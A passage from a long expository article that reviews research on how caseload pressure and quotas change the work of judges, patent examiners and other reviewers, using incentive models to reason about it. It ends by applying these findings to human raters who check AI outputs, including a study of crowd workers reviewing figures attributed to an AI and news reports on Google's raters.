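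Howell also warns that the usual margins of error can mislead when a study has few courts, and only four courts in this one gained four or more judges at once. Huang had just 11 circuits, two of them flooded with cases, so the true uncertainty around the four-point estimate is probably wider than the article reports.

### Fewer cases for Israeli judges

The Israeli experiment made judges less busy and produced much more data about what they did. In 2012 the courts appointed six senior registrars, who have a judge's powers in small civil cases, to hold evening hearings in the Central and Jerusalem districts. Administrators chose these two of the country's six districts because their courthouses were convenient, with parking, food and security guards nearby in the evening, and not because of the judges' past performance. The annual number of civil cases per judge fell by 12% in one district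 and 16% in the other, and stayed roughly level elsewhere.

Engel and Weinshall drew a random sample of 2,085 small claims that courts had closed in 2011 or 2014, leaving out those the new registrars decided. Small claims suit the study because they resemble one another. They involve modest sums, people generally argue them without lawyers, and litigants can't choose their judge. The pilot's official aim was to test evening hearings, so judges had no reason to try to look extra careful to researchers.

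| Small claims, 2011 → 2014 | Districts with new registrars | Other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the merits | 20% → 42% | 21% → 21% |
| Settlement | 38% → 30% | 48% → 49% |
| Witness heard | 55% → 67% | 58% → 56% |
| Average length of ruling | 1.4 → 2.5 pages | 1.6 → 1.5 pages |
| Full victory for the plaintiff | 9% → 26% | 11% → 10% |
| Share of the claim recovered | 32% → 47% | 34% → 36% |

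Engel and Weinshall write that plaintiffs were "at least 18 percent more likely" to win in full, but the table shows that they mean percentage points. The share of full victories rose by 17 points in the two districts and fell by one point elsewhere, a difference of 18. In relative terms, a plaintiff's chance of winning in full nearly tripled.

The rise in merits decisions held up in every version of the analysis, including one that compared each judge with their own earlier work. The increase in witnesses vanished once the researchers adjusted for case characteristics. The fall in settlements also lost statistical significance under a method designed for studies with few districts.

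Judges with more time may have pushed fewer people to compromise and decided more claims themselves. This could explain the increase in full victories even if judges had not become friendlier to plaintiffs, because a settlement usually gives the plaintiff part of the money, whereas a judgment can give all of it or nothing. The share of plaintiffs who won at least something did not change significantly, which fits this explanation.

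We don't know whether the judges decided the cases correctly. Appeals would be the natural check, but litigants appealed only two cases in the whole sample. More evidence and longer reasoning should help, but it isn't clear that settling for half of a doubtful claim is a worse result than winning all of it.

The size of the effect is also surprising. A caseload 14% lighter leaves about 16% more time for each case, yet the share of merits decisions doubled. Judges may have spent the time saved across their whole docket on small claims. These made up only about 14% of civil claims nationally, so each could have received much more time. But Engel and Weinshall think judges would more naturally favour their bigger cases. Something else may have changed in the two districts between 2011 and 2014.

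### Do judges simply work faster?

Several studies of court statistics seem to point the other way. An influential 2004 analysis of Israeli courts by Michael Beenstock and Yoel Haitovsky, described in Engel and Weinshall's review, found that judges closed more cases when more came in. Appointing extra judges did not raise the total, because each judge then closed fewer. Researchers found similar patterns in Brazil, Slovenia and Spain, and some concluded that hiring judges is a poor remedy for crowded courts.

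Kamil Jonski and Daniel Mankowski argued in 2014 that the Israeli analysis ignored the limits on a judge's time. A later study of Brazilian state courts used the measures they suggested and found that more staff did improve output.

Even if the original finding is right, it doesn't show that the extra cases were harmless. These studies count how many cases judges dispose of but don't measure how carefully they decide them. If a judge's hours stay fixed while the caseload rises by 40%, the time for each case falls by 29%. Output goes up by 40%, and an administrator who sees only the totals will conclude that the court has become more productive.

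The 2012 experiment shows the same thing when judges got help. After the registrars arrived, judges handled each case differently, but small claims took about as long to close as before, so anyone measuring only speed would have found no benefit.

### Leisure or duty?

The Israeli results, like Ash and MacLeod's, are hard to reconcile with the idea that judges care only about leisure. They are easier to reconcile with Posner's version of the theory, in which judges also enjoy deciding cases. Nobody recorded the judges' hours, so they may have used some of the time for leisure.

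Like falling dissent rates, the American surge does little to show which of the two views is right, because dutiful judges also run short of time. Someone who thinks judges act from duty can add that deferring to trial judges was the responsible thing to do when time was short.

The Israeli small-claims judges wrote longer rulings when they had the time, even though almost no one reads those rulings to judge their quality. The litigants rarely have lawyers who could do so, and across the country they appeal only a little over 1% of these cases. Other judges do read the state supreme court opinions that Ash and MacLeod studied. The Israeli evidence therefore suggests that at least some of the care judges take doesn't depend on reputation.

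That is encouraging for the use of paid raters, whose verdicts few people recheck. But the judges could slow down without losing pay, and the pilot gave them time to do so without requiring them to close more cases. A quota or deadline would have taken that time away.

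## What happens when overseers are measured by cases closed?

US federal judges have faced a deadline of sorts since the Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990. By then, caseloads had grown for two decades and lawsuits were taking longer to finish. A task force at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had proposed publishing each judge's backlog, expecting the publicity to make slow judges catch up.

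On March 31 and September 30 each year, court administrators report every motion (a request for a ruling) that a trial judge has left undecided for more than six months. Lawyers call this the six-month list. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Civil Justice Reform Act Report* also covers other overdue work, including civil cases more than three years old. The list of late motions for September 2016, U.S. Courts' *CJRA Table 8* (2017), is 2,202 pages long. Each entry names the case and gives a reason for the delay, such as "Opinion/Decision in Draft".

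A judge who appears on the list keeps their lifetime job and salary. The usual penalty is embarrassment, and perhaps a worse chance of promotion. Other penalties are rare, though in 2017 a chief judge in Mississippi stopped assigning new civil cases to a colleague who had more than fifty overdue motions. Most judges have so little at stake that the list is a hard test of whether incentives work.

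Judges do respond to the lists of overdue motions. Law Street Media's *The Two Days of the Year When Most Summary Judgment Orders are Filed* shows large spikes in rulings on the last day before each list. Summary judgment is a ruling that decides a case without a trial because the facts are not seriously in dispute. Each list includes only motions still pending on the day it is compiled, so a judge who rules on an overdue motion on March 30 stays off it.

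### The luck of the filing date

The spikes alone don't show that judges work faster, since a judge might just hold a February ruling until late March. Judges also choose which motions to finish in deadline week, so comparing those rulings with others doesn't settle whether haste causes mistakes.

It is fairer to compare motions filed about a week apart. The six months start 30 days after a motion is filed. If a lawyer files on February 25, the judge has until September 30 to decide the motion, about seven months. If the lawyer files on March 4, the motion won't have been pending long enough to go on the September list, so the judge has until the following March 31, about thirteen months.

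De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman (2020), in *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability*, used this quirk to study a hand-coded sample of 758 summary judgment motions from August and September 2011. They found that the list shortened the average motion by 10 to 30 days, but lengthened some of those with the most distant deadlines. Suja Thomas, reviewing a 2018 draft for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, reports that when judges missed the March deadline, they left about a fifth of the late motions until roughly three weeks before the September one. A motion that has appeared on one list carries no further penalty until the next.

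The draft also found that appeals courts were 40% more likely to send back cases closed in list weeks, and that rulings near the deadline favoured defendants more often. But judges choose when to rule, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than ones based on filing dates. In the published version, de Figueiredo and colleagues call their evidence of more errors "suggestive".

Jonathan Petkun, a legal scholar and economist, took the same idea much further. Petkun (2021), in *Nudges for Judges*, assembled 475,840 summary judgment motions filed between 2005 and 2014 and found a recorded ruling for about 250,000 of them. His main method is a regression discontinuity design. It lines up motions by filing date and looks for a sudden jump at the cut-off, which falls around March 1 and August 30. Motions filed just before the cut-off should resemble those filed just after it in everything except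 the deadline. If *x* is the filing date, *c* the cut-off and *Y* the time until the ruling, the effect of the extra six months is

$$\lim_{x\downarrow c}E[Y\mid x]-\lim_{x\uparrow c}E[Y\mid x]$$

or the average just after the cut-off minus the average just before it. The jump is about 0.8 months, or 24 days, in *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), a later draft of the research. The average motion took 5.4 months. In the published article, Petkun (2026), in *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance*, reports that judges resolved the most exposed matters about 14% faster than the least exposed. Younger, non-white and female judges responded more strongly.

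The comparison would fail if lawyers timed their motions to suit the list. Petkun thinks this unlikely because court schedules often fix filing dates months ahead. The raw data show an abrupt change in filings around the August cut-off, but it disappears in his adjusted counts. He also tried false cut-offs one or two months from the real ones. Three of the four showed no clear effect, and the fourth showed a small one in the opposite direction. Prisoners' cases were about two percentage points less common in the group just after the real cut-off, but this difference is too small to explain much of a 24-day gap.

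### From 14% to 4%

The list affects most motions less than the one filed on February 25, so it saves less time overall. To estimate how much it saves, Petkun fitted a smooth curve to the time judges took on motions with almost thirteen months before their first list, leaving out a window around the deadline. He used the curve to estimate how long judges would take with no list, then compared that estimate with their actual times.

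The estimated time saving was 14% for motions with about seven months before the first list and under 1% for those with thirteen months. The average was about 4%, or six days per motion. The 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from a saving of 9% to a slowdown of 1%, so the total saving is much less certain than the effect on the most exposed motions. Later delays in the same cases cancelled part of the time saved.

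### Did the rulings get worse?

In 2021 Petkun called his evidence on quality mixed. Using a simpler method, he reproduced de Figueiredo and colleagues' finding that defendants won more often under pressure, but the result did not hold up in the regression discontinuity design. His 2026 article reports that appeals courts were more likely to reverse the matters most exposed to that pressure.

According to the 2025 draft, appeals courts upheld judges' rulings about three or four percentage points more often when the judges had six more months. The extra time made no clear difference to how often judges granted motions or how often the losing side appealed. The stable appeal rate makes it less likely that the increase came from a different mix of cases reaching the appeals courts.

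Upholding fewer rulings does not necessarily mean reversing more, because appeals can end in other ways. An earlier appendix to *Nudges for Judges* (2021) covers motions filed by defendants. Appeals courts upheld 45% of the appealed rulings and reversed 7%, and nearly half had some other result. More time raised the share upheld by five to seven points but barely changed the share reversed in most versions of the analysis. The rise in reversals may therefore depend on how a researcher counts partial reversals and cases sent back for more work.

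Losing parties appealed about 27% of the rulings in the full data, so a gap of three or four percentage points among appealed rulings amounts to roughly one in every hundred of all rulings.

### A quota with penalties in Croatia

Croatia's justice ministry assigns points to each type of case and sets the number each judge must earn in a year. For a municipal civil judge, the target equals about 165 standard cases. Court presidents check progress every month and warn judges who fall behind. Judges who repeatedly earn less than 80% of the target can lose their jobs, while exceeding it helps with promotion.

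Other countries have set numerical targets for their courts. China's Case Quality Evaluation System, introduced in 2011, tied judges' bonuses and promotions to targets for cases closed and rulings reversed. Malaysia cut its backlog by about half in two years with quotas for whole courts. Spain linked part of judges' pay to their workload until its Supreme Court ruled that the scheme threatened judicial independence.

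In *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, Chen and Nagarathinam studied about 4.1 million Croatian civil and commercial suits decided between 2010 and 2016. Closures rise gradually through the month, reach about 60% above the daily average on the second-to-last day, and roughly double on the last. The surge appears every year and in all three types of court they examined. Late in the month, judges also take less time between the final hearing and the ruling.

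Losing parties were about 9% more likely to appeal these late-month decisions. The base rate is 4.3%, so this amounts to about four extra appeals per thousand decisions.

"Late-month" here means the last ten days of the month, most of which are fairly ordinary working days. If seven of the ten are working days and only the last two are unusually busy, the surge accounts for roughly a fifth of late-month decisions. If those decisions alone caused the extra appeals, each would be about two percentage points more likely to be appealed. Averaging over ten days could therefore hide a larger effect on the rushed cases, but the paper's data don't show whether the extra appeals came from them.

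An appeal also doesn't prove that the judge made a mistake. The losing party may appeal because a short ruling explained the result badly, or because enough money is at stake to justify another attempt. Chen and Nagarathinam don't report how often the appeals succeeded. The American results are better evidence here because they include the appeals courts' decisions.

### Which cases do judges save for the deadline?

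Croatian judges also choose which cases to close late in the month. Chen and Nagarathinam argue that a judge who needs to close more cases would pick easy ones. Losers appeal easy cases less often, so this choice would hide the harm that rushing does. The gap between hearing and ruling shrinks late in the month, whereas it should grow if judges were leaving their hardest cases until last.

The quota counts points, not cases, which weakens this argument because a contested trial earns more points than a routine enforcement order. A judge who is short of points on the 29th has a good reason to finish a contested case that needs only a final edit, and the loser might well have appealed that ruling whenever it was issued. The shorter gap could also mean that judges pick cases they heard recently and still remember.

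The appeal estimate stays between 0.076 and 0.094 on the statistical model's scale as the researchers add controls for the month, weekday, week and year. This stability is only limited reassurance, because calendar controls don't account for the difference between a contested trial and a simple debt claim. Chen and Nagarathinam say the effect also holds when they compare decisions by the same judge and when both sides have lawyers, but they give no figures for either test. Haste is still a plausible explanation for the extra appeals, but the evidence is weaker than in Petkun's design, where the filing date rather than the judge determines which motions face an early deadline.

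### The missing third of profits

The researchers claim that defendant companies' profits fell by about a third after a late-month ruling, compared with companies that received an earlier one, which is a very large effect for the timing of a single ruling. They matched the court records to the accounts of 248,326 defendant firms and found no similar gap between the two groups in the year before the case closed.

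According to the regression table, firms with rulings earlier in the month saw their profits rise by about 0.40 on a logarithmic scale after the case closed, which is nearly 50%. For firms with late-month rulings, the change was about 0.40 − 0.39, or almost nothing. This is odder than the headline suggests, because an explanation has to cover both why profits would jump after an ordinary ruling and why a late-month ruling would almost exactly cancel that jump.

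The measure, the logarithm of profit plus one, may be part of the answer. It falls by about 9.2 when a firm's profit goes from 10,000 to zero. If just over 4% more firms in the late-month group made that change, that alone would produce the whole 0.39 difference. The measure is also undefined for losses of more than one unit, and the paper doesn't explain how it treats firms that lose money.

It is also unclear why haste would hurt defendants in particular, since some careless mistakes should help them by wrongly rejecting a good claim. Losses for defendants alone would make more sense if rushed judges favoured plaintiffs, or if late-month cases were of a different kind, but the paper doesn't compare who won late-month cases with who won the others. Without that comparison, the profit figure is weak evidence about how much harm rushed judgments do.

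### A target for immigration judges

In October 2018, the US Justice Department introduced performance targets for its immigration judges, who decide whether the government can deport someone. The department expected each judge to complete 700 cases a year, nearly three per working day, and to have few decisions reversed on appeal. Judges who fell short risked a poor employment review.

*The Trump Effect on Immigration Court Cases*, by Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues, examined hundreds of thousands of decisions from 2012 to 2020 to see whether the trend changed when the policy began. Deportation orders against people who missed their hearing increased drastically. Orders issued after a judge had considered the merits rose modestly, particularly among judges who leaned Democratic.

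A judge can close a case much faster when the person isn't there to argue it, so we would expect a target for completed cases to produce the larger increase. But the study has no comparison group of immigration judges exempt from the target. The government was also changing other immigration policies in these years, and more people may have missed their hearings for reasons unrelated to the judges. Blasingame and colleagues explain the result mainly in political terms, saying that the administration wanted more deportations and the quota put pressure on judges to order them. Pressure to close cases quickly would produce much the same pattern in these data.

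### Why the measured task wins

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed what happens when an employer can measure only some of what a worker does. Petkun's draft explains their multitask model with a schoolteacher whose evaluation depends on pupils' results in reading and maths. The teacher should also teach pupils to work together, but no test measures that, so the teacher will probably spend less time on it.

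For a judge, the measured task is speed and the unmeasured one is care. A simple version of the model gives the judge a payoff of

$$b\,s-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[s^2+(1-q)^2+sq\right]$$

where *s* is effort spent on speed, *q* is care, and *b* is the reward for speed. The term (1 − *q*)² represents the judge's own standards, since a judge with nobody watching would choose one unit of care. The term *sq* makes care harder for a judge who is hurrying. The payoff is highest when *q* = 1 − *s*/2, which gives these results:

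| Reward for speed (*b*) | Effort on speed (*s*) | Care (*q*) | Value to the employer (*s* + 3*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the employer values a unit of care three times as much as a unit of speed. Every increase in the reward for speed then leaves the employer worse off, even though the judge looks more productive. In this example, that happens whenever a unit of care is worth more than twice as much as a unit of speed. The employer would do better to pay a fixed salary and accept some delay.

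The result depends on the term *sq*. Without it, the judge would choose one unit of care whatever the reward for speed. That could be roughly true when work is late because of procrastination. A motion that has sat untouched for five months can get the same three days of attention in month six as in month nine. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, tested deadlines on 1,500 referees, the experts who review papers for an economics journal. Referees given four weeks rather than six submitted substantially sooner. A $100 payment for meeting the deadline also sped them up, without reducing their intrinsic motivation. The six-month list probably removes some idle waiting as well as some careful work. That would fit its clear effect on speed and its smaller, less certain effect on appeals.

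Adding a measure of quality doesn't necessarily offset the pressure to close cases. Croatia's evaluations include how often higher courts uphold a judge's decisions, and the American immigration targets included a limit on reversals. But a Croatian judge's shortfall in points shows up within a month, while the reversal rate covers several years. Suppose a judge closes 165 cases a year, 65 of them late in the month. At four extra appeals per thousand late-month decisions, rushing would add one appeal about every four years, and the higher court might uphold the decision.

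Raters, whose tasks a platform can easily time, don't face even that small risk.

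## When does saving effort lead to approval, and when to rejection on a technicality?

A judge with a deadline can usually close a case in more than one way, and some ways take far less work than others. In 2007 the US Social Security Administration told the judges who rule on disability claims to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year, when 56% of them were deciding fewer than 500. Their union sued, arguing that the target pushed judges to award benefits. A judge who denies a claim has to write a decision that will survive an appeal to the courts, whereas nobody can take an award to court. The union's president, Randall Frye, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that "the easy way out is to pay the case", since an award might run to three pages and a denial to 15 or 20.

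Posner (2015), in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*, ruled against the judges, holding that the law they relied on does not protect them from the side effects of a genuine production target. He compared them to workers on a poultry line, who bone each chicken less thoroughly when the belt speeds up. But he noted evidence that the judges who decide the most cases also award benefits more often. The agency did not want this, since it was under pressure to spend less on disability benefits.

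That evidence doesn't show that hurry caused the awards. A generous judge may get through more cases simply because awards are quick to write.

### The cheapest verdict

The union's argument is one case of a more general claim that an overseer who is short of time tends to reach the verdict that takes the least work to justify. That work includes finding a ground for the verdict, writing it down, and dealing with any follow-up, such as an appeal.

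Suppose an overseer has looked at an output and thinks it is bad with probability *p*. Getting the verdict right is worth *v* to the overseer. Justifying a rejection takes *w*<sub>R</sub> minutes, justifying an approval takes *w*<sub>A</sub> minutes, and each minute is worth *t*. The overseer will reject only if

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t\,(w_R - w_A)}{2v}$$

If both verdicts take equally long to justify, the overseer rejects whatever is more likely bad than good, however busy they are. Suppose instead that a rejection takes two minutes longer and a correct verdict is worth $1. When a minute is worth 10 cents, the overseer rejects outputs that seem at least 60% likely to be bad. If pressure to meet a quota raises the value of a minute to 30 cents, that threshold rises to 80%. If approval takes two minutes longer instead, the same pressure lowers the threshold from 40% to 20%, and the overseer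 rejects more outputs that are probably fine.

Pressure should therefore push verdicts toward approval in some institutions and toward rejection in others, depending on who has to justify which decisions. A higher bar for rejection should produce more missed errors and fewer needless rejections, so overall accuracy could go up or down.

The claim would be circular if we decided which verdict takes less work by seeing which one became more common. Even appeals judges disagree about whether it takes less work to affirm a ruling or to reverse it. A fair test needs a setting where the rules determine in advance which verdict takes less work, and patent law comes close.

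### Patent examiners with less time

A US patent examiner must grant an application unless they can state a reason to refuse it. Some reasons, such as an inadequate description of the invention, need no research. To show that an invention isn't new, the examiner has to find an earlier patent or publication that covers it. Showing that it is obvious usually takes longest. The examiner starts from a source that covers part of the invention, then has to argue from other sources or common knowledge in the field that a skilled person would have found the rest obvious.

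Granting a patent requires almost no explanation. Even a vague, weak refusal takes longer to write, and the applicant will probably reply to it, which makes more work for the examiner. In a 2014 draft, Frakes and Wasserman explain how the Patent Office traditionally counted this work. An examiner earned one credit for the first response to an application and another when the examiner granted the patent or the applicant gave up. The office encouraged examiners to meet their quota of credits every two weeks. "I'm essentially fighting for my life," one junior examiner told consultants in 2010.

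*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) uses promotions at the patent office to study the effect of giving examiners less time. Each step up the pay scale cuts the time allowed for an application by roughly 10 to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

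The researchers followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner with their own earlier record. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so examiners should not receive better inventions to review after a promotion.

| | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 | Same change, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
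| Applications granted | 68% | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Obviousness as a share of grounds for rejection | 45% | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner, not the applicant, supplied | 55% | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| US patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan | 44% | not reported | −7.0 points |

As examiners got less time, they granted patents more often, supplied a smaller share of the earlier work cited in them, and relied less on the ground for refusal that takes the most work. The researchers estimate that the office's overall grant rate would be about 14 percentage points lower if every examiner had as much time as a GS-7 examiner.

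The grant rate jumps at each promotion and eventually falls again while the examiner stays in the grade. Examiners with nine or more years at GS-14 granted patents at a rate over five percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. This pattern counts against the explanation that examiners grant more patents as they gain seniority, either because they get better at spotting what deserves one or because they grow lax. Higher pay doesn't explain the jumps either, since examiners kept getting raises during their years at GS-14. Examiners seem to slowly learn to find good grounds for refusal in the time they have, and then a promotion reduces that time.

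Promotion to the highest grades also lets examiners sign off their own decisions, so they may grant more because nobody is checking. Frakes and Wasserman answer that grant rates also rise at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. They also argue that an examiner who was slacking would have no reason to cut back on obviousness rejections in particular. This is less convincing, because those rejections take the most work and a slacker would drop them first. The decline in grants after each promotion is stronger evidence, because changes in supervision could explain it only if supervisors relaxed their checks at each promotion and then gradually tightened them. In either case, examiners who cut back on effort ended up granting more patents.

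Comparison with the European and Japanese patent offices suggests that many of the extra patents were weak. Those offices spend more on each application and apply broadly similar rules, so their decisions are a rough benchmark. Suppose a GS-7 examiner grants 60 of every 100 applications, and both foreign offices would allow 49% of those, or about 29. At GS-14 the examiner grants 70, and both foreign offices would allow 42% of those, again about 29. The ten additional patents would then include none that passed in both places. If the examiner grants 19 more instead of ten, about four of them would pass. These are round numbers, and the seven-point fall in the share allowed abroad has a margin of error of about four points either way. The comparison also covers only inventions whose owners sought protection in the United States, Europe and Japan.

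### Courts turn cases away at the door

A patent examiner has to justify a refusal, but in court the plaintiff first has to show that the case belongs there. A judge can dismiss a case because the plaintiff has not suffered the kind of injury that gives a right to sue (standing), because the dispute has not developed enough for a court to decide (ripeness), or because the papers arrived late or incomplete. If judges under pressure favor the verdict that takes the least effort, they should issue more of these threshold rejections as the pressure grows.

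The evidence from US federal courts is suggestive at best. Epstein and colleagues see two motives behind the rules of standing, limiting workload and keeping out lawsuits that judges dislike politically. Their statistics on effort mostly concern dissents, not dismissals. To separate workload from politics, a researcher could compare dismissals for lack of standing in busy and quiet courts and check whether busy judges also turn away suits they would be expected to favour.

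Posner is similarly tentative in the Social Security case. He writes only that "maybe" some judges dismissed cases earlier than they would have liked when federal caseloads grew steeply in the 1960s and 1970s. Huang offers more concrete evidence, an estimated rise in dismissals in the two courts flooded with immigration appeals, though those dismissals include settlements. The Israeli small-claims judges also fit the claim, because they decided more cases on the merits when their caseload fell.

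Humberto Gomes de Barros, a judge on Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the country's highest court for federal law outside constitutional matters, described this practice in a 2006 speech that the court published. He told his colleagues that each of them dealt with about 13,000 cases a year, or nearly 36 a day with no days off. To defend themselves, he said, they had refined the rules of procedure and used them to avoid hearing appeals, leaving the questions those appeals raised undecided. He added that this was possible only because, in more than 90% of the cases, the court had already settled the question and the losing side had appealed just to gain time.

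When overloaded courts reject appeals on technicalities, Brazilian lawyers call it "defensive jurisprudence". *Jurisprudência Defensiva* (Pinheiro and Dias, 2021) describes how the high courts treated an appeal as non-existent if the lawyer had forgotten to sign it or to attach a power of attorney. The procedural code of the time let judges give people a chance to correct a defect in their representation, but the high courts held that this rule did not apply to them. A new code in 2015 made clear that they had to follow it too. According to Pinheiro and Dias, many of the old practices have since disappeared, but overloaded courts keep finding new ones.

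If nine appeals in ten are hopeless, a court has good reason to dismiss them quickly. But a forgotten signature has little to do with whether an appeal raises a new question, so throwing out unsigned appeals probably removes good and bad ones at about the same rate, as a lottery would.

### A better filter in Senegal?

Senegal's filter was more closely tied to the merits. A 2013 decree let judges reject a civil or commercial claim at its first hearing if the evidence was poor. It also required them to finish the pre-trial stage, in which the parties assemble their evidence, within four months. Before the decree, a badly documented claim went through the whole pre-trial stage, and the judges then ruled on the thin evidence.

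*The Speed of Justice* (Kondylis and Stein, 2021) studied 5,297 cases that entered Dakar's main court between 2012 and 2015. The court's six civil and commercial chambers adopted the reform at different times over about five months, so the researchers could check that changes came with the reform in each chamber rather than with some other event.

The average pre-trial stage had lasted 157 days, and the reform shortened it by 46. For every 100 cases, judges rejected about 17 more at the first hearing and sent nine more straight to a decision. They also set more strict deadlines when a party asked for a postponement. If the 17 rejected cases would otherwise have taken the average 157 days and now ended almost at once, the rejections alone would account for roughly 27 of the 46 days. The true figure is lower if judges would have finished these cases sooner than most.

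The time saved was valuable because companies lost between 3% and 5% of their monthly revenue for every 100 days a case spent in pre-trial. The researchers also found no fall in quality. Judges did not send more cases back for further evidence, their written reasons were as long and cited as many articles of law as before, and the parties were no more likely to say they would appeal.

But these measures cover only cases that reached the decision stage, so they leave out the claims that judges rejected at the outset. They may also make the reform look better than it was. If judges had removed the worst-documented claims, the remaining cases should have looked better prepared than before, so the lack of improvement could hide a slight decline in care.

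A threshold rejection is efficient if cases that fail the test are much more likely to be weak, and if someone with a good case can easily fix the defect and come back. The Senegalese rule does well on the first condition because a claim with poor evidence probably would have lost. The French term for these rejections means roughly "inadmissible as it stands", which suggests that claimants could return with better papers, but Kondylis and Stein don't follow the rejected claimants, so we don't know how many did. Brazil's old rule on signatures meets neither condition. It saved the judges time by letting them evade the question the appeal raised.

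### An experiment with AI suggestions

Promotions and court reforms change many things at once, but in the experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the researchers could change the effort that one verdict required and nothing else. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. On each of ten screens, the workers saw a figure attributed to an AI and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors. Participants could mark a figure as correct without doing anything more, but a random half had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

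Participants who had to type the right value flagged fewer figures. They missed more of the planted errors but made fewer false corrections (marking a correct figure as wrong), as we would expect if the extra work made them more reluctant to reject figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. That difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took, so accuracy was no lower among those who had to type the value, with or without the adjustment.

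Saving effort may not be the whole explanation. Having to supply the right value can also work as a second check, because someone about to flag a correct figure has to look for a better one and may realize there isn't one. But it can also keep someone from flagging a real error because they can't work out the right number.

The effect on accuracy also depends on how common errors are. The researchers scored seven of the ten answers, and four of those seven figures were wrong. In a queue where only one figure in fifty is wrong, nearly all the mistakes a reviewer could make are changes to correct figures. The typing requirement would probably look even better on accuracy there, although it would still let more errors through. For many AI outputs that would be a bad trade, because an unnecessary edit wastes a minute, while a wrong dose in medical advice can hurt someone.

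Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. In one table, the suggested figure was right, but it took specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

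These gaps don't prove that reviewers avoided the harder checks. They spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they got it right or wrong, and some of the questions may have been too hard for them. But a developer who saw only the corrections would see many fixed typos and might conclude that the reviewers had been thorough.

Beck and colleagues also promised half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no clear effect. It may have been too small, since it was worth 7.5 pence to someone with an average chance of winning, on a task that paid £1.95. Participants may also have been doing their best already.

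It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among those who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts and were more accurate overall, even though they made more false corrections.

The experiment's task was short and had no tight deadline, so it shows that people respond to the effort a verdict takes even when they aren't rushed. The patent study shows what happens when time runs short. Neither study covers raters who compare AI answers all day.

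### Which verdict is cheapest on a rating form?

A developer who designs a rating form also decides how much work each verdict takes. Suppose the developer has raters mark each answer as acceptable or not, and sometimes asks them to write a reason.

| A written reason is necessary for | Cheapest verdict | Expected effect of hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection only | Approval | More missed errors, fewer needless rejections |
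| Approval only | Rejection | More good answers rejected, fewer missed errors |
| Both | Approval with a stock phrase, or rejection for an obvious formatting fault | Factual errors pass and formatting faults fail |

Only the top row has something close to a direct test, in the typing experiment. The other two are predictions.

Even when raters must give a reason for either verdict, approving an answer takes less effort than rejecting it. A rater can call almost any answer "clear and accurate" without checking anything, but to reject one, the rater has to find and name a specific fault. A developer could narrow the gap by asking raters who approve an answer to name one claim they checked and the source they used.

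Formatting rules let raters reject some answers with almost no effort. Suppose each answer must list exactly five items, all of them real. Counting the items takes five seconds, and checking the facts takes five minutes. Out of 100 answers, suppose ten have the wrong number of items and ten contain something false, and the two faults are independent. A rater who only counts will reject ten answers. On average, one of those will also contain a falsehood, and the other nine false answers will pass. A rater who checks only facts will also reject ten.

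The two raters have the same rejection rate, and each can give a true and specific reason for every rejection. An auditor who only checks the stated reasons will find nothing wrong with the first rater's work. To find the problem, the auditor would have to recheck some of the approved answers.

Rejecting an answer for its format still makes sense when another program has to read the answer and can't, because the answer is then useless even if it is accurate. When the format is only a preference, the rating form could let raters record the fault and go on to check the facts, much as the 2015 Brazilian code has judges ask for the missing signature instead of throwing out the appeal.

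Raters who compare two answers don't approve or reject either one, but the same reasoning applies to how strong a preference they report. If they must explain choosing "much better" but not "slightly better", hurried raters will probably choose "slightly better" even when one answer is plainly wrong.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether outputs are correct and another correct the ones the first group flags. Flagging an error would then take one click, the same as approving. The first group would probably catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, because its members wouldn't have to come up with a better answer. The second group would have to sort out the false alarms, so the developer would still pay for some of the work the first group was spared.

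## What do people who check AI outputs do under time pressure?

In September 2025 the Guardian published interviews with ten workers who rated Google's AI. They said their time limit had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15, and that they were told to "just get the numbers done". They could also no longer skip topics they knew nothing about. When two raters disagreed, they met and were pressured to align their scores.

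US raters hired through the contractor GlobalLogic earn $16 to $21 an hour, according to *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, Tangermann's summary of the interviews for the news site Futurism. One rater felt pressure to work faster while she was handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

Raters made similar complaints when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. Some told Bloomberg that they had too little time to check answers about drug doses, Chang reported on the blog OnLabor. Their guidelines read "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check", so a rater who relied on a quick web search was doing what the job required.

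### When the timer decides the pay

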